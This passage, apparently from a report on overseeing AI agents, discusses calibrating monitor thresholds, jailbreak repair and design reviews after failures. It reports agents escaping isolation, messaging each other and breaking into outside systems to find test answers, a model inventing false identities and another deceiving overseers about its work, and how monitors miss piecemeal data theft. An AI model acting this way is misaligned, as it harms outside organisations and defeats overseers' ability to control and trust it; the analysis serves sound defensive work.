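The agent that copied customer data in small pieces scored 41, below the team's alarm threshold of 60. People who favour retuning don't find this surprising, because a team that tolerates missing 5% of harmful transcripts should expect some misses. If the true miss rate is exactly 5%, the chance of at least one miss is just over 50% in the next 14 harmful transcripts and 87% in the next 40. They see a miss as ordinary new data and think the team should retune by changing the threshold or refitting the scorer, leaving the rest of the design alone. A team that reopened the whole design after every miss would spend much of its time investigating a monitor that was working as expected.

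Retuning is also quick. The team can lower a threshold in an afternoon, but a design review can take weeks, during which other agents may do the same damage. Delay is worse for a refusal threshold, because people share jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests such safeguards, reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that a jailbreak already public for an earlier DeepSeek model also worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

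No one can offer a design that never fails. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that attackers had publicly broken even advanced defences within hours of their release. Researchers spent a decade trying to make image classifiers resist manipulation and made only limited progress. If every design will have flaws, a company needs a fast way to fix them.

### From a confirmed miss to a new threshold

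The team starts by confirming the label. Two people who have not seen the score read the transcript and decide whether the agent did something harmful. They also check that the monitor was running and received the whole transcript. These checks matter because a threshold based on 20 cases depends on the lowest one or two scores, so a single mislabelled transcript could determine the threshold for everyone.

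Next, the team adds the score of 41 to its calibration set and applies the same rule as before. If it tolerates a 5% miss rate, 22 × 0.05 = 1.1, so it sets the alarm threshold at the lowest of the 21 scores, which is now 41. If it tolerates 10%, 22 × 0.10 = 2.2, so it sets the threshold at the second lowest score, 63, and the monitor would miss the same transcript again, which a 10% tolerance allows. If the team finds that result unacceptable, its real tolerance is below 10%, and it should change the stated figure rather than just override the rule for this case.

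Then it rechecks false alarms. Suppose 1% of harmless transcripts score 60 or more and 8% score 41 or more. On 10,000 harmless transcripts a month, the lower threshold raises the number of false alarms from 100 to 800. If the reviewers can't read 800, the team has to refit the scorer, for example by rewriting the monitor's prompt or training it on the missed case. (Some failures leave no workable threshold at all, because harmless transcripts score just as low.)

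Refitting takes more care than moving the threshold. The team must score all its transcripts again, because the old scores came from the old monitor. It also can't use the missed transcript both to train the new monitor and to calibrate it. It can still calibrate the new monitor on the other 20 if nobody used them in the refit. If the team tries several refits and keeps the one that does best on those 20, it is again choosing a version partly for its luck.

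Finally, the missed transcript becomes a regression test, a known failure that every later version of the monitor has to catch. Software engineers do the same with bugs, which tend to come back when somebody changes nearby code. Language models can give the same transcript different scores on different runs, so the team should run each test several times. A pass shows that the monitor still catches the old failure, but it is little evidence about the miss rate, since the team chose or built the monitor to pass.

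### Adjusting after every case

In 2021 the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which makes retuning automatic. The team keeps its target miss rate, α, but sets the threshold using a working error level, αₜ, which changes after each confirmed harmful case:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the monitor missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and γ is the step size. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, one miss lowers the working level by 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, which lowers the alarm threshold or leaves it unchanged. Each caught case raises the level by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. So 19 catches undo one miss, which is the ratio of catches to misses at a 5% miss rate.

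The method does not need exchangeability. Attackers can change their methods every week and the long-run average still comes out right, for a simple reason. Adding up the updates over T harmful cases with M misses, starting from 0.05, gives a final working level of 0.05 + 0.01 × (0.05T − M). This can never fall below −0.0095, because at a level of zero or less the monitor flags everything and cannot miss. Rearranging gives

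M ≤ 0.05T + 5.95

In 1,000 harmful cases the monitor can miss at most 55, or 5.5%. In 100 it can miss at most 10. In 20 it can miss at most 6, or 30%, so a team that sees 20 harmful transcripts a year would wait a long time for a useful bound on its average miss rate. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the threshold move further after every miss.

Even small steps can cause problems when there are few calibration cases. With 20 scores, a working level of 5% sets the alarm threshold at the lowest score. One miss reduces the level to 4.05%, which is too low to set a threshold from 20 scores, so the monitor would flag every transcript until the team had confirmed another 15 harmful ones. With 200 scores, the same miss would only move the threshold from the tenth lowest score to the eighth lowest.

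The average also treats all misses alike. A monitor could keep its average miss rate within 5% for ten years and still let through a transcript in which an agent deleted the company's backups. Worse, the update depends on the team learning about the monitor's misses. Reviewers confirm every harmful transcript that the monitor catches, but the team records a missed one only if somebody finds it. The level stops drifting when the effects of recorded misses and successes cancel out, which happens at a true miss rate of 1/(1 + 19q), where q is the share of misses that the team discovers.

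| Share of misses discovered | Miss rate in the team's records | True long-run miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 5% | 9.5% |
| One in five | 5% | 21% |
| One in ten | 5% | 34% |

Even if its threshold missed a third of all harmful transcripts, a team that found one miss in ten would see the record it had hoped for.

### Recalibrating without using up the guarantee

A team that prefers a limit on the miss rate of its current threshold has a different problem if it recalibrates often. A 95% confidence level applies to one threshold, set from one calibration set of a fixed size. If the team recalculates the threshold after every new case, each recalculation is another chance to get one whose miss rate exceeds the limit. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that with the usual corrections, the true error rate will almost surely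 exceed the limit repeatedly as the calibration set grows.

Hultberg and colleagues' method builds on conformal risk control, so it can handle losses of different sizes as well as simple misses. At each calibration size n, a team using it subtracts a margin from the tolerated rate and picks the least cautious threshold whose average loss on the known cases stays below this reduced rate. With a probability the team chooses in advance, say 90%, every threshold in the sequence keeps its true error rate within the original limit. The team can recalibrate and stop whenever it likes. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log log n / n), and Hultberg and colleagues prove that a margin that shrank any faster would eventually fail.

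The anytime-valid formula is hard for small teams to use because it requires more than twice as many harmful cases. At 90% confidence, a team needs 45 harmful cases with no misses to support a 5% limit from a single calibration. With the anytime-valid formula, it needs 111 before it can set any threshold above "flag everything". For a 15% limit the figures are 15 and 33, so the team with 21 transcripts could use the ordinary method but not the anytime-valid one.

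The method works much better for false alarms, because the team receives thousands of harmless transcripts and may want to recalibrate every week. If the team knows in advance that it won't need a threshold until it has, for example, 2,000 harmless cases, it can choose a version of the formula that allocates none of the permitted error to smaller sets, which makes the later margins tighter.

### Learning from one example

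A missed case can also help the scorer catch similar ones. Peng and colleagues (2024) tested how well a defence could work with a single example of each type of attack. They used six types of jailbreak against three language models, each protected by a guard, a smaller model that checks every request and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

One example is too little to train on, so the researchers had another language model write variations on it, up to 1,000 attempts for each type of attack. They then trained the guard on these variations together with harmless requests, and reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Without the reset, the guard could have blocked more attacks only because it blocked more of everything, which lowering the threshold would have achieved without retraining.

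The success rate of new attacks fell by a factor of more than 240 for the familiar types and more than 15 for variants the guard had not seen. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, though Peng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the training included harmless requests from the same collection as the test. Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers trained the guard on the original examples alone, attacks of both kinds succeeded about 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variations.

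The gap between 240 and 15 is a reason to test a repair on variants of the reported attack as well as on the attack itself. Another defence in the study, automatically written text filters, also cut the success of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15 after one example. The filters did considerably worse on the variants, so a team that rechecked only the reported attack would have overrated them.

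Even the factor of 15 may overstate the method's benefit. The researchers prepared the variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would look for weaknesses in the new guard. They also assumed that the company could recognise a successful attack soon afterwards by analysing the model's output. They say rapid response may be inadequate where one harmful answer can do great damage. Help with a pathogen may be such a case. Rapid response works best when an attacker needs many exchanges, or tries small things first, so that the company has time to act.

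### Repairs at Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026, Anthropic released a model, learned that its safeguards had failed, and repaired them. Three days after the release of the model, Claude Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it, having learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for all of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, which took about two weeks. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

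The 99% applies to the technique that Amazon reported, which corresponds to the familiar attacks in the study by Peng and colleagues, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variants. Still, the failure seems to have been mild. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and it had deliberately set the classifier to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got into this safety margin but didn't reach the dangerous abilities behind it. A wide margin makes retuning safer because the first failures are more likely to be minor.

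False alarms can also prompt retuning. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and accepted that this would frustrate people with legitimate questions while it refined the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. Refused questions go to a less capable model, and the number of these transfers fell by about 85%. The paper gives no such figure for misses, and says only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use material. A company that reports a reduction in one type of error should also report the rate of the other.

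Before releasing Astra, OpenAI reran the jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure its safeguards still covered them, and began a new round of attacks with its latest automated attackers. It also has a rapid-response programme that investigates new reports day and night. Anthropic announced a team to watch the main jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock.

OpenAI also turned one failure into a more general test. In what it calls the Hugging Face incident, agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into another organisation's systems. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from that test and surrounded them with security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. This is better than replaying the original incident, because a model could avoid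 that exact mistake and still make a similar one. How much Astra's result rules out depends on the number of runs.

Some evidence suggests that constant repair makes attacks harder. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reported that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system they tried. By July 2026, some companies' safeguards had improved. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared four leading models under identical conditions. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Neither comparison separates the effects of retuning and better design, and the companies with the strongest safeguards did both.

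### Grading the failure

A company that receives many reports of flaws has to decide which to fix first. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each flaw by severity, and AI developers have begun to copy the idea. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. It grades how much capability an attacker gains, how wide the scope is, and how easy the jailbreak is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

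An earlier draft from Anthropic, for cybersecurity only, shows how such a rating can work. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn into a real attack?
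- How easily could an attacker find it?

If the answer to the first question is "no further", the jailbreak is informational and the scoring stops. Otherwise, the total score determines a provisional level. Assessors may raise that level but not lower it, which prevents a company from downgrading an inconvenient report after adding up the scores, although assessors still choose the individual scores.

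One reason to raise a failure's severity rating is that no repair is available in the near term. This sensibly limits the case for retuning, since the argument from speed no longer applies if the repair is slow. The rating also records how serious a failure is, which a miss rate leaves out. Adaptive conformal inference would count a borderline coding request and a working attack on a power grid as one miss each, but a severity rating would put them levels apart.

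Who grades severity also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for repairs and never guarantee that they will act. A shared scale would at least make these disputes easier to settle.

### A reported failure is not a random draw

Statisticians object that conformal calibration and the anytime-valid version both assume a case's score doesn't affect whether it enters the calibration set. The team noticed the transcript that scored 41 because it was a miss, and it could be a miss only because its score was low. Once the team adds it, the 21 scores are no longer exchangeable with the next one, so the exact guarantee no longer holds.

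The objection is correct, but in this case the formula errs on the safe side by overstating the miss rate. It assumes the alarm is set at the lowest of 21 exchangeable scores, which would give an average miss rate of 1/22, or 4.5%. Suppose instead that many teams each set the alarm at the lowest of 20 scores, wait for their first miss, and lower the alarm to that score. If every miss is equally likely to be discovered, the new score falls at a random point in the range that the old alarm missed, which halves the average miss rate from 1/21 to 1/42, or 2.4%.

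Adding a missed case also never raises the threshold under the ordinary rule. One more case moves the rank up by at most one place, and the missed case's low score fills that place. A lower threshold cannot miss more cases than a higher one, so the old limit on the miss rate still holds as long as the population of harmful transcripts hasn't changed. The team can lower its alarm threshold to 41 and still quote the 13.9% limit from its 20 original cases. It cannot quote 13.3%, the limit for 21 randomly drawn cases, because the 21st was not drawn at random.

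Adding the cases that the monitor caught is more dangerous. They are easy to collect because reviewers confirm them every week, but all of them score above the threshold. Suppose the monitor misses 10% of harmful transcripts, and the team recalibrates to a 5% target using many newly caught ones. The new threshold excludes the lowest-scoring 5% of those, so the true miss rate rises to 14.5%. After another round it is 18.8%, although each calibration appears to meet the target.

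The remedy is to keep two sets of cases. The calibration set holds only cases that the team found without regard to their scores, and the regression set holds the known failures. The team calculates a threshold from the calibration set and then, if necessary, lowers it until the monitor also catches every case in the regression set, which preserves the guarantee.

New calibration cases then have to come from somewhere other than the alarms. The team could send reviewers a random sample of all transcripts. But if one unflagged transcript in 10,000 is harmful, a team that reads 200 of them a month will find about one miss every four years. Staged attacks are quicker to collect, and the team can use them if the people who write them don't see the monitor's scores, but the limit then applies only to attacks like theirs.

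## The case for reviewing the design after a failure

Lowering the alarm threshold to 41 would catch another agent that stole customer data in exactly the same way, but the next agent might copy the data in smaller pieces and score 30. People who favour a design review think the team should first find out why a serious theft scored so low. Perhaps the monitor scores each action separately, and copying a few records looks like ordinary work. If so, the score reflects the worst single step, while the harm comes from the total, and no threshold on that score can distinguish an honest agent from one that steals a few records at a time.

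The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar argument about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Gas had already eroded seals on earlier flights. NASA claimed a safety factor of three because one seal had eroded to only a third of the depth at which it would fail. Feynman replied that the designers had never meant the seals to erode. He wrote that "erosion was a clue that something was wrong," and that nobody could calculate a margin from a process they didn't understand.

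IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related control systems, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Nobody can predict exactly when a relay will wear out, so engineers give it a failure rate. A software error is a systematic failure, which recurs whenever the same conditions do, and people can remove it only by changing the design or the way they build or operate the system.

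A 5% miss rate could mean that the monitor misses one in 20 of every kind of harm, or that it misses every slow theft and slow thefts make up 5% of all harms. The case for retuning rests on the assumption that misses are random, as in the first situation, but the scores of a few known cases can look the same either way. In the second situation, an agent that steals slowly will evade the monitor every time.

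### The argument behind a threshold

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It starts with a claim, breaks the claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For the team's monitor, the main claim might be that staff will stop a harmful agent before it does serious damage. A threshold of 60 supports that claim only if several other things are also true:

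| Premise | What the team assumes | A finding that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Harmful transcripts score higher than harmless ones | A theft in small pieces scores like routine work |
| Coverage | Every transcript reaches the monitor | One department's agents run on a server the monitor can't see |
| Data | The 20 known cases resemble later ones | All 20 came from clumsy agents |
| Installation | The monitor in use is the one the team tested, and its alarms reach somebody | An update turned off the alerts |
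| Threat model | Agents act alone, and harm builds up slowly enough to stop | Two agents split a theft between them |

Safety engineers call a finding that breaks a step in the argument a defeater, a term they took from the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim. If the team claimed that its monitor catches every theft of customer data, the transcript that scored 41 rebuts the claim. An undermining defeater discredits the evidence, such as the discovery that the team left an awkward transcript out of the calibration set. An undercutting defeater shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the monitor may have caught all 20 known cases, but if none of them was a slow theft, that is little evidence that it would catch one.

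A claim that the monitor misses at most 15% of harmful transcripts allows for some misses, so one more doesn't disprove it. But that miss can weaken the argument for the 15% figure if it reveals a kind of harm that the calibration set didn't contain. The team can't tell from the score alone whether this has happened, so it has to read the transcript and compare it with the 20 in the calibration set.

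A safety case can also be an empty exercise. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and had gathered documents to support that conclusion. Looking for defeaters is meant to counter this by giving somebody the job of finding out how the argument could be wrong.

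### A repair that lasted three days

The clearest AI example of a repair without a review comes from OpenAI. In May 2026, agents the company was training found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately and offline. They left the messages in a shared service that supplied software packages, and by July 4 their activity had knocked it out.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company opened a security incident on July 5. Its security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the messages. Cybersecurity tests then resumed, and by July 8 agents had regained internet access by another route and were exchanging messages again. Over the following days, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI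 models and datasets, to look for answers to their test.

The July repair had the same weakness a threshold change would have, because it closed the known routes without changing the setup. Agents with strong hacking skills and reduced safeguards were still working on extremely hard problems, next to a shared service connected to the outside.

The leaders who handled the July incident and the repair also didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Another internal team had seen an agent using the messages, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders might have learned this from a review that began by collecting everything the company already knew.

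### From the event to the failed premise

A design review starts by reconstructing the event from logs, including who knew what at each point. This takes outside help when staff may have reasons to favour one account of the event. OpenAI worked with the security company CrowdStrike, and its board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. METR and Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations, ran a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. Their 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

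The reviewers then work through the premises. According to OpenAI's account, several had failed together. OpenAI had tested and validated the agents' isolated environment, but the agents combined flaws that nobody had known about. Its monitors, which read models' written reasoning, covered many training runs and most internal coding work, but not these tests. The tests also gave the agents a reason to cheat, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems. Those 198 made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed in their messages. Training had made matters worse by sometimes rewarding agents for getting round their restrictions.

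This list includes no thresholds, and one alarm did go off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using the messages to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. With a more sensitive alarm, the same staff would have received the same information.

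The next step is to search for other cases with the same cause, which teams tend to skip when they retune. By July 28, OpenAI (2026) had found that its models had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also reviewed earlier training and found that severe forms of unauthorised communication had become more common during one run. The team with the monitor could similarly search old transcripts for agents that copied many small batches of data, whatever score each transcript received. If it found six more, it would know that it had missed a type of theft and not just one unlucky case.

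### What may keep running

A review can take weeks, so somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of getting that decision wrong. In October 2018, one crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor led automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. The design assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and respond correctly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software, and had airlines give pilots clearer instructions. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed. In March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

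The temporary measure depended on pilots reacting correctly, which the first crash had put in doubt. OpenAI's restart in July had the same flaw, since it relied on isolation that had just failed. A team that keeps its monitor running during a review should therefore add a safeguard that doesn't depend on the monitor's score. For example, it could limit how many customer records any agent can read in a day.

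After the break-in, OpenAI immediately paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided workload by workload what could safely restart. It also paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which models learn from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28.

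OpenAI paused partly because of the incident and partly because Astra, which had no part in the break-in, might have reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction" to Hugging Face specifically. Even so, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

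Anthropic also paused and restarted its training selectively after its models broke into outside systems during its own tests. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it paused its higher-risk training environments on unreleased models for several weeks while it built a classifier to monitor them. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until someone has reviewed them by hand.

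### Who can stop the work

International aviation rules require an investigation after accidents and serious incidents involving larger aircraft. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates and the FAA decides whether an aircraft may fly. The investigators therefore don't have to defend an earlier decision to certify the aircraft, but their recommendations take effect only if the FAA acts on them.

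Under IEC 61508, it takes less to reopen a design. Performance below target, a systematic fault or a change in how people use the equipment can each justify a request for a modification. Engineers then analyse which hazards the change could affect, go back to the earliest design stage it touches, and repeat the later stages. Under this approach, a team that rewrote its monitor's prompt would have to calibrate the monitor again, rather than only check it on the missed transcript, and perhaps reconsider what the monitor was supposed to detect.

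OpenAI had no rule of this kind strong enough to stop the test on June 27. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. American nuclear plants have long had a similar default. If a required safety system is out of action and no listed remedy applies, operators have an hour to begin shutting the reactor down. Such rules help because the person on call no longer has to prove that something is wrong before stopping expensive work.

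OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up a problem, so dangerous activity could continue for about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, since OpenAI found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, this was partly a regression test, and a different kind of attack might take longer to detect.

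### A test made from the incident

OpenAI also turned the incident into the test on which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. For each problem, OpenAI hid a second copy of the answer in a system outside the task. Breaking into that system took real effort, but less than solving the assigned problem. A well-behaved model should leave the system alone however often it fails to solve the problem. Astra left it alone in every run and solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of them.

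OpenAI's percentages imply that this test had at least about 400 runs. OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases, and even one such case would round to 0.2% only with at least that many runs. No attacks in 400 independent runs would give a 95% upper limit of about 0.75% on the attack rate, so the small number of runs is not the main worry for this test.

But all 400 runs used two planted services placed around very hard hacking problems, so they weren't 400 different situations. OpenAI warns that the zero result provides limited evidence about other tasks. It also found that models often reasoned about how the test worked, and that Astra's reasoning frequently raised the possibility that the task was impossible on purpose. A model may behave better than it would elsewhere if it identifies a task as a possible trap.

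A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which OpenAI reports in the same document, shows how much a change of setting can matter. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking problems in a simulated network where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions outside its task in 60 of 499 runs (12%). In some of those runs, it invented false identities to get harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it took malicious actions outside its task in 2 of 500 runs.

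Astra often suspected that this environment was a simulation too, sometimes for good reasons, so the 12% may overstate how often it would behave this way on a real network. Even so, OpenAI had not fixed the underlying behaviour, despite the zero on the test built from the incident. That test was good evidence that one repair had worked, but it could not replace the review's search for related failures.

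### The classifier that never ran

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifier for blocking dangerous requests about biology and chemistry didn't run on the system that collected feedback from contractors, so no threshold could have blocked those requests there. The Next Web reports that the contractors had 133 million conversations with the filters off, and that about 50,000 people took part. A configuration setting intended for internal testing had turned off the blocking and also, unexpectedly, the logs that would have recorded suspicious conversations.

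The arithmetic is simple. If a monitor sees a share c of all harmful cases and misses a share m of the ones it sees, its overall miss rate is

(1 − c) + c × m.

If the monitor sees 80% of cases and misses 5% of those, it misses 24% overall. Lowering the threshold until it flags everything it sees still leaves a miss rate of 20%. Coverage of the contractors' conversations was zero, so the miss rate there was 100% at any threshold. Recalibration would not have exposed this fault either, because the classifier could have performed perfectly on every test case without ever receiving the contractors' conversations.

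A much simpler check would have found it, such as sending a known dangerous request through each system every day and confirming that the classifier blocked it. The absence of alarms was also suspicious, because even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would have produced about 133 flags.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a newer model to scan the conversations it had kept, and staff read 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk and that did not come from deliberate safety testing. They found no case where the model had given usable help with a weapon. That is reassuring about the 62, but the scan's miss rate was unknown. The discovery also invalidated an argument Anthropic had already published. Its Risk Report of February 2026 had left the contractor system out of its scope, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company revised its rating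 for known chemical and biological weapons after the fact.

Mowshowitz, who read the August report closely, said he would have expected mistakes at least as bad but would not have expected Anthropic to disclose them. Outsiders can learn from a failed premise only if the company admits it relied on that premise.

### A model that stayed in the laboratory

In September 2026, OpenAI applied the same thinking to a whole model before anything had gone wrong in public. It confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all, though it had planned to launch the model in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when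 that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI could have released the model with a more sensitive monitor. That might have stopped some unauthorised actions, but it would also have interrupted honest users more often. The model also gave false accounts of its work, which would have made unauthorised actions harder for the monitor to detect. OpenAI instead decided to focus on improving the safety of later models, which it expects to be even more capable.

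The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a finished product because it failed alignment tests, even when that product was better at long tasks than anything the company had released. To complete the review after shelving the model, the company also has to find out why training made it more deceptive, because the same cause could affect its successors.

### What reviews cost

OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A smaller company might have to take its only two security engineers off everything else for a month, while attackers remain active.

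Reviewers can also be very confident in a wrong answer. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people judge an outcome to have been more predictable when they know it happened. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have". To decide which is right, a reviewer would need to know how many alerts like the one on June 27 had turned out to be harmless. If 500 had, the decision to carry on would look much more reasonable.

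Investigators also tend to find the causes they know how to fix. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. It also objects that the technical report has almost no quotations from the models' reasoning or from employees. The blog post does quote the agents at length. Better isolation and wider monitoring are sensible repairs whatever the deeper cause. But a company that stops there may never ask why its agents were so willing to attack strangers' computers for a test score. OpenAI did at least look for an answer in how it trained them.

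The most practical objection is that nobody can review every failure. When OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 internal coding tasks, its monitor flagged 34 for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without asking. At that rate, a company with a million such tasks a month would have more than 600 flags. If each led to a full investigation, reviewers would soon be copying conclusions from one report to the next, and a serious case would get no more attention than the others.

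### Triggers for a review

Defenders of design review reply that a team can decide in advance which failures deserve one. The easiest trigger to write is severity. For example, a team might review every case in which an agent reached another organisation's systems or permanently destroyed data, even if the monitor was within its permitted miss rate. Near misses should count too, because an agent that reached the backups but didn't delete them has revealed the same weakness as one that deleted them.

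Repeated misses are harder to interpret because some are just bad luck. Suppose the team tolerates a 5% miss rate and checks 20 new harmful transcripts, found without regard to their scores. If it reviews the design after four misses, it will review a monitor that meets the 5% target unnecessarily only 1.6% of the time. But it will fail to review a monitor that misses 20% of harmful transcripts 41% of the time. Counting misses is therefore too slow on its own when cases are few. A better rule is to start a review after the second miss with the same apparent cause, since missing two slow thefts is better evidence about the design than two unrelated misses.

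The last trigger is a broken assumption, even if it has caused no harm. If the safety case depends on every transcript reaching the monitor, a single unmonitored server is enough to start a review. This works only if the team has written down its assumptions where other people can find them. OpenAI meant its agents to work separately and offline. If that had been a written premise, with a named person to call when it failed, the team that saw agents exchanging messages in late May could have started a review about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

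## Will the next case resemble the calibration cases?

Even after a review, the team must calibrate its monitor on existing transcripts and then use it on new ones. Both limits it can quote from 20 clean cases, 4.8% on average and 13.9% with 95% confidence, assume that the next harmful transcript comes from the same population as those 20. People who favour a statistical guarantee think this is often close enough to true, and that a team can calculate how much the guarantee weakens when it isn't. People who favour a safety margin expect the next attack or the next model to differ in ways that no calibration set covers.

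Whether the next case resembles the calibration cases depends on what changes. Agents' work may drift as staff give them new tools. A new case may involve a kind of harm that the calibration set didn't include. Attackers may work out where the threshold is and stay below it. A model may also behave better when the situation looks like a test.

### Ordinary drift

Statisticians often measure drift by the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to the same event. Suppose the monitor's alarm is at 60 and the scores of harmful transcripts change like this:

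| Monitor's score | Earlier harmful transcripts | New harmful transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60 (missed) | 5% | 10% |
| 60 to 79 | 35% | 27% |
| 80 or above | 60% | 63% |

If we treat all scores within a band as the same, the distance is half the sum of the differences, or (5 + 8 + 3) / 2 = 8 percentage points. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that the error rate can rise by at most this distance, so a 5% miss rate could become 13% at worst. This is because the distance limits how much the probability of any event can change, including the probability that a score falls below the threshold.

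In the example, the miss rate rises only to 10% because some of the change happened well above the threshold. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives a usually tighter bound based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference in the share of cases below any single score. In the example, this distance is 5 percentage points, so the bound is exactly 10%.

The team doesn't know either distance. With 20 old and 20 new harmful transcripts, the usual Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a change only if the shares below some score differ by at least 45 percentage points between the two samples, so the miss rate could double without the test detecting it. With 10,000 old and 10,000 new harmless transcripts, a difference of about two points is enough. The team can therefore measure drift in its false alarms and recalibrate. It would need to do this after a change like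 the one in the ConformalGuard email test, where a different archive pushed false alarms past their 1% limit. For misses, the team can use the bound to calculate how much a given drift could raise the miss rate, but it has to guess the drift.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

A team that notices a change can still make things worse by correcting for it. In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested triage rules on the records of 123 lung-cancer patients, 28 of whom had died within two years. The risk model came from another group of patients with a higher death rate. Each rule either released a patient's case without review or sent it to a doctor.

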